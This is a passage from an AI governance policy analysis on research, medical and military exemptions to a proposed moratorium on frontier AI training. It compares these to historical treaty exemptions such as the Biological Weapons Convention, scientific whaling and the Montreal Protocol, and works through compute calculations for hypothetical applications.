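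### Could the laboratory build what the moratorium forbids?

MAGIC promises to expand only after proving safety, but Miotti concedes in *Taking control* that experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe. MAGIC might therefore never train anything above the limit if its members took the promise literally. If they accepted weaker evidence, the exemption would depend on the judgement of people who wanted to continue.

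The Intelsat plan relies on a "responsible scaling policy", which ties further development to the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The policy would need two-thirds of the vote. Miotti criticises company policies of this kind because they treat development as safe until a test finds a danger, and no list of tests is complete. International approval would help with enforcement, but it wouldn't improve the tests.

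The laboratory's own interests are a further problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends limiting training computation for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. Finke expects groups with an economic stake in AI to work hard to meet any such condition, whatever its purpose. The staff of a joint laboratory would have a similar stake if their budget and careers depended on the next training run, so somebody else should decide whether it goes ahead.

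### Leaks, and people who go home

A model with 100 billion weights fits on a portable drive and could run on a cluster small enough to escape inspection under the MIRI draft. One theft could therefore put a model that exceeds the limit into use outside the laboratory. Belfield, using a scale from the research organisation RAND, reported that no AI company then had security likely to stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders, let alone a leading state. A government laboratory could presumably do better, but disconnecting its computers from the internet would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out.

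Training methods are even easier to take, since researchers can remember them. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that MAGIC might find a way to get the same capability from a smaller model, and that if the method leaked, others could use it to make the largest existing models much stronger.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is cited as evidence that a project with 130,000 workers can keep a secret. It kept the secret from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union during the war.

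The British team also shows how staff can legally use what they learned to build a similar programme at home. The United States cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, but William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, then led the British effort to build a bomb, which Britain tested in 1952. MAGIC's contracts would forbid scientists from joining similar projects after they left, but it is hard to see who would enforce that if a scientist's own government wanted the work done.

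Rules for leaving the agreement would affect this risk. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. A departing member with scientists from the joint laboratory could start a national programme quickly. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and the surrender of large clusters, which would give the other members more time to respond.

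### The Baruch Plan and CERN

*Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, another proposal for a joint laboratory, names both the Baruch Plan and CERN as models.

The Baruch Plan is the closer precedent for MAGIC. In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and license the harmless uses. An earlier US government study had concluded that inspectors could not reliably keep national nuclear programmes peaceful, and that an international body should therefore do the dangerous work itself.

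The United States would surrender its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto over punishments. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A joint AI laboratory would raise a similar problem, because American and Chinese developers would have to stop training before they knew whether the laboratory would treat both countries fairly.

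The analogy fails in several ways. Only one country had the bomb in 1946, whereas Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. China would therefore have more to bargain with than the Soviet Union did. The US government also owned its bomb programme, whereas private companies own most frontier AI and would want compensation. A nuclear authority could account for its uranium, but a laboratory can't prove that nobody has copied its weights. The authority was never created, so the Baruch Plan provides no evidence about how well an international monopoly would work.

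CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that countries can share an expensive research facility for decades. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 because the largest accelerators had become too costly for most of them to build alone. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as a precedent for controlling a technology by concentrating its equipment in one place.

But CERN dominates its field because large colliders are expensive, and no law stops another country from building a larger one. AI companies already pay for frontier training themselves, so a joint laboratory could have a monopoly only if governments banned its competitors. CERN's convention also excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public, while MAGIC would have to keep many of its results secret. Belfield considers the F-35 fighter programme a better comparison, since allies shared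 a sensitive technology under American leadership and got different levels of access. That programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers Intelsat because it expects AGI to be mainly a commercial technology.

### A laboratory that needs no exemption

Some joint work could start without training above the limit. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes a "CERN for AI" that would arrange access to companies' existing models so that outside researchers could test and compare them. This would help safety researchers who now depend on a company's permission to study its models.

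Countries could also develop inspection equipment together. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the example of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union, though still military rivals, tested seismic methods for checking a treaty that limited the size of nuclear tests. Both needed measurements they could trust. A joint laboratory could test power meters and network taps in the same way, and it would train inspectors instead of frontier developers.

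If the laboratory's researchers identified a safety question that they could not answer using existing models, members could approve a single larger run with a fixed FLOP ceiling and give a separate body the power to stop it. This exemption would be much narrower than MAGIC's, which has no fixed ceiling. The new model would still be worth stealing, so members would need to put security in place before the run began.

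## How have research and peaceful-purpose exemptions been abused in earlier treaties?

Treaties that ban something dangerous usually exempt some scientific, medical or industrial uses. Some of these exemptions let a government continue much of what the other members thought they had stopped, while others worked reasonably well. The wording mattered, as did who checked the exempt work and whether anyone had set a numerical limit.

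### The Soviet drug company

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I, in the text published by the American nonprofit NTI, bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", without naming any particular germ. Vaccine makers need live pathogens, and so do army doctors who test protective equipment, so a flat ban would have stopped useful medicine. But the article gives no figure for a justified quantity, and the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

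The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, after deciding to build a much larger weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) describes two edicts. The first, a top-secret edict in 1971, gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of an organisation called Biopreparat. The second, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, which gave new laboratories an innocent explanation.

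The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes a civilian drug and vaccine company with about forty sites that served as a cover for biological weapons work. Roughly half the staff developed new weapons and the other half worked on cures and antidotes, so a visitor could have seen real medical research. Biopreparat's weapons scientists tried to make germs more useful in war than natural ones, for instance by giving plague bacteria genes for resistance to common antibiotics.

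The programme ran for about twenty years. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. No scientist defected from the programme until 1989. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the weapons work and admitted the violation in 1992, but under Vladimir Putin senior officials have again called the programme strictly defensive, which would bring it under Article I's exemption for "protective" purposes.

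The lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which kept its promise. It gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and in August 1972 four Soviet officials visited its former weapons facilities. Their leader complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons scientists later told interviewers that the KGB had briefed them that American weapons research was continuing, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas considers this distrust an important influence on the Soviet decision, though he thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the American programme had ended. Better inspections might therefore not have changed their minds, but they would have made it harder to claim that the programme was continuing.

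Negotiators later drafted an inspection protocol. The United States rejected it in 2001, and no replacement has been agreed.

### India's "peaceful" bomb

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply heavy water for it. India promised Canada that the reactor and its products would be "employed for peaceful purposes only", in the wording quoted by Abraham and Ramana. The American contract limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Neither clause mentioned explosives.

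The reactor produced plutonium, and India claimed the right to use it in a nuclear explosion as long as the purpose was peaceful. The claim was less strange then than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union were both testing nuclear explosions for digging and mining, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which India had not joined, provided for sharing any benefits. But a State Department telegram (1970) set out the American view that nobody could distinguish the technology of a peaceful explosive from that of a weapon, and Washington told India so in November 1970.

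Around the same time, India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) reports that Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau then warned India directly against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. The safeguards on the reactor were too weak to enforce the warning. In 1972, Canada's atomic regulator thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and record it as scrap or processing losses.

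India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. In his telegram *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, sent that day, the American diplomat Schneider (1974) noted that India did not accept the American reading of the contract. He had also reviewed India's public statements and found "no dissimulation". India had apparently broken its suppliers' understanding of the agreement without lying about it. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that Raja Ramanna, who had helped lead the project, told the Press Trust of India in 1997 that "the Pokhran test was a bomb".

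Canada cut off reactor fuel and equipment, but the Soviet Union supplied India instead, and CIRUS kept running until 2010. The longer-lasting response came from the exporting countries, which formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales. In *The History of the NSG*, the group attributes its creation to the 1974 explosion. It published its first guidelines in 1978, which did not affect what India already had.

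### Fuel for nuclear submarines

The NPT forbids most of its members from having nuclear weapons, but it doesn't forbid other military uses of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks these members' material under agreements based on a model text, INFCIRC/153. According to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023), the negotiators of that text included paragraph 14 because they needed a rule for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine reactors.

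*Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2017) sets out the steps for suspending safeguards on nuclear material. The state tells the IAEA about the activity, confirms that it has not already promised to keep the material for peaceful use, and promises not to make weapons from the material. The state and the IAEA then agree when safeguards will stop and how the state will report the total quantity and composition of the material. Safeguards start again when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA's agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

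Carlson (2021), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, points out that the ban on nuclear weapons still applies to the submarine fuel, but that the IAEA may have no way to verify that nobody has diverted it.

States have not yet had much chance to abuse this weakness, since none had used paragraph 14 by 2017. Canada came closest in the late 1980s, when it considered taking uranium out of safeguards before sending it abroad for enrichment. The IAEA wanted to keep the material under safeguards for as long as possible. Canada also considered a direct deal between militaries that would bypass paragraph 14, but it abandoned its submarine plan altogether.

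Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS pact with Britain and the United States has revived the issue. Critics estimate in a paper circulated through the IAEA in 2024 that the submarines would need 4 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 bombs. That is 25 kg per bomb, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon. The AUKUS partners reply that the uranium would be hard to remove because Australia would receive sealed reactors that never need refuelling.

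Even the word "peaceful" has no settled meaning here. The heading of paragraph 14 calls naval propulsion a non-peaceful activity, but Brazil and Argentina declared it peaceful in a 1991 agreement. Their safeguards agreement with the IAEA therefore provides for "special procedures" and avoids describing them as a withdrawal from safeguards.

### Whaling for science

Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets a government license its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". It can set whatever catch limit it "thinks fit", and the rest of the convention doesn't apply to the catch. The government must report the permits and send its plans to the convention's Scientific Committee, which can comment on them but cannot reject them.

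In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected at first, withdrew its objection in 1986 and began an Antarctic research programme, JARPA, the following season. JARPA killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. In November 2005, before the Scientific Committee had finished reviewing the results, Japan started a larger programme, JARPA II, with no end date. Japan planned to kill 850 minke whales a year, about twice JARPA's annual figure, as well as 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Article VIII of the whaling convention also allowed Japan to sell the meat.

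Japan's actual catch was very different from its targets, which stayed the same throughout. It killed 853 minke whales in the first season and about 450 in each of several later ones, but only 103 in 2012–13. It caught a total of 18 fin whales over seven seasons and no humpbacks.

Australia took Japan to court in 2010. According to ASIL's *Australia v. Japan*, Japan argued that whaling under Article VIII was wholly outside the convention and that the judges had no power to assess its permits. The judgment, the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), rejected this. Whether whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The judges instead asked two questions:

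- Does the programme involve scientific research?
- Are its design and implementation, including the number of whales killed, reasonable for achieving its stated objectives?

The Court did not define scientific research or decide whether Japan's objectives were worthwhile. It accepted that JARPA II broadly involved research and that selling the meat did not by itself make the permits unlawful. The programme failed on the second question. Japan had not studied whether it could kill fewer whales by other methods, and had done little to justify its sample sizes. It said it could get useful results from the smaller catch but kept the larger targets. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives.

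By twelve votes to four, the Court ruled that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. Japan had therefore broken the moratorium, even though the Court found, by thirteen to three, that Japan had complied with its duty to submit the plans for review.

The test was sensible, but it came 27 years after the first research season, by which time Japan had killed more than 10,000 minke whales under the two programmes. Japan ended JARPA II, but in late 2015 it sent its fleet back to the Antarctic under a new research programme, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

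### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a pesticide gas that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for "critical" uses. An applicant had to show, among other things, that it had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The treaty's members then approved a tonnage for each country and use, normally for a single year.

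At first, the parties to the Montreal Protocol exempted a lot of methyl bromide. UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) lists the uses approved in one July 2005 decision, including 437 tonnes for American pepper fields, 41 tonnes for American dry-cured ham and 2 tonnes for Canadian pasta factories. The Congressional Research Service's *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* describes objections from environmental groups and some member states, which wanted a quick and definite end to the chemical's use.

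UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024) gives the totals since then:

| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 18,700 | about 16,050 |
| 2006 | about 15,610 | about 13,410 |
| 2007 | about 10,670 | 9,161 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,572 |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 |
| 2017 | 341 | 290 |
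| 2020 | 111 | 83 |
| 2022 | 44 | 44 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The increase in 2015 came when developing countries reached their own deadline and began to apply. According to UNEP, Canada made the only request for 2025, for 2.85 tonnes to fumigate a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, and has committed not to apply for 2026.

Countries applied openly and reported what they used, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. The early exemptions were probably too generous, because the members approved about 86% of what applicants requested in 2005. But each approval expired, so a country that wanted more had to make its case again while farmers elsewhere were switching to alternatives.

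The figures slightly overstate the phase-out. Some farmers used old stocks that needed no new exemption, and UNEP's panel thinks unreported stocks in developing countries may still be around 1,000 tonnes. The protocol also exempts fumigation for quarantine and before shipping, with no tonnage limit or annual application, and this use is still thousands of tonnes a year. The two exemptions cover different needs, so the comparison isn't exact, but use has fallen far less under the one with no limit or expiry date.

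### A stricter exemption for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also allows research on the substances it bans. Its strictest rules cover the Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents such as sarin. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a state to make or use these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A state may never hold more than one tonne of them in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

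Production must take place at a single small facility, apart from limited quantities made elsewhere. The convention limits each reaction vessel to 100 litres and the larger vessels to a combined 500 litres. The state declares the facility's location and design in advance and reports every year on what it made, used and stored. Inspectors visit and can install monitoring instruments.

The rules are lighter for smaller projects. A state may approve one other site to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and further sites to make up to 10 kg a year each for research or medicine. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare its production or accept inspections under these rules.

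One tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people, but the limit is meant to prevent a military arsenal. A Soviet general quoted by Zilinskas put his country's chemical stocks in the thousands of tonnes. The convention has not stopped all use of chemical weapons. Syria used them after joining, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. But neither case seems to have depended on the research exemption, which a state could not use to justify holding a large stock or running an undeclared plant.

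The Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals was slow to change. The *Declarations Handbook* (2022) of the OPCW, which enforces the convention, records that members first amended the list in 2019. They added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, including agents of the type used in Salisbury. The convention already banned any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but its strict Schedule 1 rules did not apply to these agents until the 2019 amendment.

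The same convention has a much looser exemption for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", which permits toxic chemicals with no tonnage limit. States declare which riot control agents they hold, but not how much. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful sedatives into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years over whether the exemption covers such drugs. In 2021 a majority of members decided, over objections from Russia and others, that it does not cover spraying them as an aerosol.

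### What made an exemption easy to abuse?

| Exemption | Who judged the purpose? | Limit on quantity | Inspection | End date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peaceful biology | Each state | "Justified" amounts, with no figure | None | None |
| India's reactor | India, over its suppliers' objections | None on plutonium | Weak | None |
| Submarine fuel | Each state | None, but the IAEA learns the total | Suspended | When the fuel returns to peaceful use |
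| Scientific whaling | Each state, until the 2014 judgment | Set by the state itself | Review of plans, without a veto | None |
| Critical uses of methyl bromide | All members together | Tonnage for each country and use | Annual accounts | Usually one year |
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Each state, from a closed list | One tonne | On site | None |
| Law enforcement chemicals | Each state | None | Names of riot control agents only | None |

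All the abused exemptions let a state judge its own purposes. The Schedule 1 system does too, but it has worked. The difference is that its inspectors can measure how much of a chemical a facility makes, which is simpler to check than purpose. A state that holds more than one tonne has broken the rules, whatever purpose it claims.

A numerical limit helps only if someone other than the country using the exemption sets it. Japan had a precise annual target for whales, but it chose that target itself. An end date matters most when the reason for an exemption should disappear over time, as it did for methyl bromide. Annual expiry would add little to the exemption for toxic chemicals, because doctors and defence laboratories will need small amounts indefinitely.

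Seven exemptions are limited evidence, and the states' motives varied as well as the rules. Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons badly enough to break an explicit ban, so stricter wording alone would not have stopped them. Commercial interest in methyl bromide fell as substitutes improved. Good drafting probably can't make a determined government comply, but it can take away a plausible excuse and give other countries earlier warning, which helps a good deal if a secret project needs years to succeed.

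### Research runs

The MIRI draft's rule for small training runs resembles the 100-gram rule for chemistry laboratories. Researchers need no permission for runs below 10²² FLOP, so nobody has to argue about the purpose of thousands of small experiments. Larger runs need approval from outside the country, which is a clear improvement on Article VIII of the whaling convention.

Under the draft, a member state monitors its own "controlled" research and a division of the technical body reviews it, an arrangement closer to the whaling system. If the division can only comment, a government could continue a project after an unfavourable review, as Japan did. The division should have the power to stop a project. The draft does let the director move research into the prohibited class in an emergency, which the whaling committee could not do.

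The International Court's second question would also work for AI. Suppose a laboratory asks for ten post-training runs of 10²³ FLOP each, to test whether a method for keeping a model honest still works after long reinforcement learning. Inspectors could ask why it needs ten runs instead of two, and whether a smaller model would be enough, without having to judge the theory behind the method. They could later compare the planned runs with the actual ones. If the laboratory stopped after three runs, published nothing and still asked for ten the next year, research would probably not be the main reason for the request.

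It is harder to decide whether the laboratory could sell the result. The Court accepted sales of whale meat because Article VIII permits them, provided that Japan killed no more whales than the research reasonably required. With AI, the by-product is a more capable model, which is what a moratorium is meant to prevent. A research exemption should therefore bar commercial use of the model and require the laboratory to keep the weights secure or delete them afterwards. These conditions would also remove much of the incentive to disguise product development as research.

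The one-tonne limit applies to a whole country, while the MIRI draft's limits apply to single runs. A national annual limit on exempted computation would make it harder to split a large project into many approved pieces. It would be a cruder measure than a limit in tonnes, because ten small models don't add up to one large one. It would be most useful against repeated post-training of the same model and long series of experiments to find better training methods.

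### Medical carve-outs

"Medical" would be as open to broad interpretation in an AI treaty as "prophylactic" was in the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat also shows why inspectors shouldn't exempt an institution because of its reputation. A company could run a real drug discovery programme and train a general model in the next building, so approval should apply to a particular training run, with its own data, code and FLOP ceiling. The previous sections' tests for relabelled models would then apply to that run.

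Negotiators should also agree on what an exemption means before anyone relies on it. The United States told India what it thought "peaceful" meant ten years after signing the heavy water contract, and India disagreed. An AI agreement could avoid a similar dispute by stating that a medical purpose never covers training a general-purpose language model above the ordinary limit, even if many doctors will use the model.

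The rule of a single declared facility may suit medical AI surprisingly well. Epoch AI found a little over a dozen biological sequence models within a factor of ten of 10²³ FLOP. Twelve runs of 10²³ FLOP come to 1.2 × 10²⁴, which a site with 1,000 H100s could complete in two weeks at the speed the MIRI draft assumes:

1,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

1.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.2 million seconds ≈ 14 days

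Failed runs and preliminary experiments would multiply this several times, but one or two such sites in each large country could probably meet current demand, and researchers could use them remotely. But each site would need constant inspection, because it could also train a forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP general model in about 12 days.

Annual expiry would be useful too, but it would not shrink medical exemptions as it shrank the methyl bromide exemptions. Farmers found substitutes for methyl bromide and asked for less each year. The computation used to train the top protein language models has been growing 3.7-fold a year, so their developers will ask for more. The technical body would have to refuse some worthwhile projects or let the exemption grow.

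It would also have to update its limits much faster than the OPCW's members updated their list of chemicals, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability.

### Military sites

Armed forces already use AI, and they will not want foreign inspectors reading their prompts. The obvious compromise is a rule like paragraph 14, under which a state would withdraw a declared number of chips from inspection, promise not to train forbidden models on them, and return them to civilian monitoring later.

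This would be much more dangerous for AI than it is for submarines. Making a bomb from submarine fuel requires opening a reactor and processing the uranium, which takes time and might attract attention. An operator can switch a chip from answering questions to training as soon as a different program is loaded, then switch it back before it returns to inspection. At the speed used above, 10,000 withdrawn H100s would reach the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 28 hours and the Sanders bill's 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days.

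A quantity limit alone can't solve this. To make sure that a withdrawn group of chips needed at least a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, negotiators would have to limit it to about 32 H100s:

10²⁴ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 32

No major military would accept so few chips. A better arrangement would keep military chips under restrictions that don't reveal the content of the work. Inspectors could require the military to group the chips in small pods with slow links between them, check the cables, and install a power meter outside the building. These methods would still miss some reinforcement learning and any training that fits inside one pod. The military would give up some efficiency and reveal roughly how much electricity its computers use, but it could keep its prompts and models secret.

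A general exception for "national security" would be the worst option. Each government would decide for itself whether its training qualified, with no limit on chips, no inspection and no end date. The United States and China would both have good reason to assume that the other was using the exception to keep training, much as Soviet officials assumed that American weapons research had continued. Neither could prove that it had stopped, even if it had.

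## Who should grant, review and withdraw exemptions?

Most of the treaty exemptions that have been abused let a government decide whether its own activities qualified. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a hospital in Brazil could not train even a medium-sized model until an American and a Chinese inspector had both approved it in writing at the data centre. That makes abuse harder, but it gives two governments great power over everyone else's research. The draft also leaves out some of the procedure that applicants would need.

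### An application under the MIRI draft

For an ordinary run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, Scher and colleagues set out these steps:

1. The developer's government reports the code, data and planned FLOP to the technical body before the run starts. A log records the staff's access to the data, and if they can't see enough, the body may refuse the run.
2. The technical body approves a set of small changes that the developer may make during training. The developer must report each change it makes.
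3. The American and Chinese inspectors decide whether to approve the run, and either can refuse. They may not take data or storage devices away.
4. During training, the technical body can monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. It can also test the finished model.
5. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can order a pause. The order can cover one run or a whole class of runs, and lasts until the body considers it safe to continue.

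A run above 10²⁴ FLOP also needs an exemption from the technical body, whose Director-General must deem the activity safe. The Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, oversees the technical body, and either country can veto the exemption. The draft doesn't specify whether the inspectors must then also approve the exempted run. But step 3, read literally, applies to every run above 10²² FLOP, so each country would get two chances to stop an exempted run.

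The earlier version on the book's website, *Article IV*, required a two-thirds vote of the council to grant an exemption. On a two-member council, both members would have to vote yes, while on a nine-member council, six could grant an exemption even if the United States and China both objected. Under the later text, an exemption needs no votes in favor, but a single veto blocks it, however large the council becomes.

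### Essential uses under the Montreal Protocol

The methyl bromide exemptions belong to a wider system for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol's members adopted rules for "essential" uses in 1992, in UNEP's *Decision IV/25*. A use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and if it has no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, members should allow new production only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce their use and emissions, and existing stocks can't meet the need.

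Under the Montreal Protocol, a company can't apply for an exemption directly. Its government nominates the use at least nine months before the members' annual meeting, or six months for halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. At least three months before the meeting, a panel of experts reports on the quantity, the duration and what would make alternatives available sooner. A working group of the members discusses the report, and then the members decide. The panel also reviews old exemptions to identify uses that no longer qualify.

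In 2013, the parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed China 235 tonnes of CFCs and Russia 212 tonnes for medical inhalers. These exemptions covered only 2014. UNEP's *Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties* lists a separate decision for the Russian aerospace industry. The procedure is slow, and a government that misses the deadline normally has to wait for the next annual meeting. But each applicant has to explain to other governments why it still needs the chemical.

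### The pause on virus research

The United States used a much quicker procedure in October 2014, when it stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security", according to *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

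Under HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), a scientist who wanted an exception first contacted the funding agency's staff, who decided whether the pause applied and whether the work might qualify for an exception. If they thought it might, the case went to the head of the agency, who had to record the decision in writing.

NIH first identified 18 projects and asked the scientists in charge to assess whether the pause covered their own work. Within two months it had granted seven exceptions, five for MERS and two for flu, and had not refused anyone, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014). Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports final figures from NIH director Francis Collins, which show that 10 of the 21 affected projects received exceptions. Neither account says how many projects applied,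 so the refusal rate is unclear.

The grounds for the MERS exceptions are fairly clear. KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reported that the researchers wanted to alter the virus to make mice ill so they could test vaccines and drugs. The press reports did not identify the flu studies or the reasons for exempting them. According to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the funds for two other paused projects went to safer work under the same awards.

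Almost half the affected projects passed the "urgent" test, so it was probably not very strict. But the pause also lasted much longer than planned. HHS had expected the review of the research to take 12 months, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause after 38 months. Officials can refuse nearly every request during a short pause, but they will come under more pressure to make exceptions if it runs long.

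NIH funded the research, decided which projects the gain-of-function pause covered and granted the exceptions. Its decisions about coverage later caused the most trouble. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes a dispute over an NIH-funded coronavirus project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics argue that the pause should have stopped the project, while NIH reportedly concluded that it did not meet the criteria. If NIH was wrong, the project skipped an exception procedure it should have gone through. A moratorium would have the same weakness if each government decided which of its own training projects needed approval.

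### A hospital consortium asks for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a group of Brazilian hospitals wants to train a diagnostic model with 50 billion weights on scans and laboratory results equivalent to 10 trillion tokens. The model would output the probability of each disease and would not read or write text. By the usual rule of thumb, the run needs:

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is three times the MIRI draft's limit and about as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3 took. A thousand H100s could do it in 35 days at the speed the draft assumes.

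Under the MIRI draft, Brazil would submit the code and data, and the Director-General would judge whether the project was safe. Brazil's case is quite good, because a model without language is far from a general assistant. Inspectors would still have to check the data. If a scan takes 10,000 tokens, 10 trillion tokens would be a billion scans, and the hospitals would have to show where they got them or how often they planned to reuse the same ones. Training could start once the project had an exemption and both inspectors' approval. The technical body might ask for a checkpoint every week and test whether the model was becoming unusually quick at learning unrelated tasks.

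The draft includes no test of whether the hospitals need such a large model, which would be the main question under the Montreal rules. Diagnosis is plainly necessary for health, but the expert panel would also ask about alternatives, including existing models, the closest AI equivalent to existing stocks of a chemical. It would probably tell the hospitals to train a version with 3 × 10²³ FLOP first. That run would need the inspectors' approval but no exemption, and it would take three and a half days on the same chips. If the smaller model diagnosed nearly as well, the application would fail. If results were still improving steadily with size, the hospitals could reapply with much better evidence.

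Under the virus-research rule, Brazil's health ministry might decide alone, even if it was also funding the project. A better general diagnostic tool is useful but hard to call urgent unless an epidemic is under way. But NIH accepted mouse models whose benefits depended on later vaccine and drug tests, so a sympathetic ministry might well grant the exemption.

| | MIRI draft | Montreal essential-use rules | Virus-research pause |
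| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main question | Is it safe? | Is it necessary, with no feasible alternative? | Is it urgently necessary? |
| Who decides | The technical body, subject to two vetoes | All members, after an expert report | The head of the funding agency |
| Time to decide | No deadline | About nine months | No deadline; the first seven took up to two months |
| Expiry | None stated | Usually a named year | None stated |
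| Probable first answer to the hospitals | Yes, with conditions, unless either power objects | Train a smaller model first | No, unless there is an epidemic |

A moratorium would do well to combine the first two questions. A safety test alone would let through many large runs that nobody needs, adding to the inspectors' work, while a test of necessity could approve a run that is useful but dangerous. The US biosecurity advisory board combined similar tests in its January 2016 draft criteria, recorded in its minutes (NSABB, 2016). Risky virus studies would be acceptable only if their benefits justified the risks and no safer method would work as well.

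### Deadlines, limits and appeals

The earlier version would approve an application automatically after 30 days unless the agency extended the deadline. That would be risky for a large training run, because the run could be approved just because the agency had a backlog. But with no deadline, either power could block a foreign competitor by never replying. A reasonable compromise would be to treat an application as refused if the agency hasn't replied after, say, 60 days, and allow an appeal. For DNA or weather models below 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft already permits a presumption of approval, a lack of reply could safely count as approval.

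The draft sets no upper limit on an exempted run and no end date for an exemption. The hospitals' permission should cover one run, cap it at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP including restarts, and set a date by which training must finish. An expiry date gives interested parties a fixed moment to lobby for renewal, a drawback Finke describes for whole agreements. That matters less for a single 35-day run than for a standing exemption for, say, all self-driving cars.

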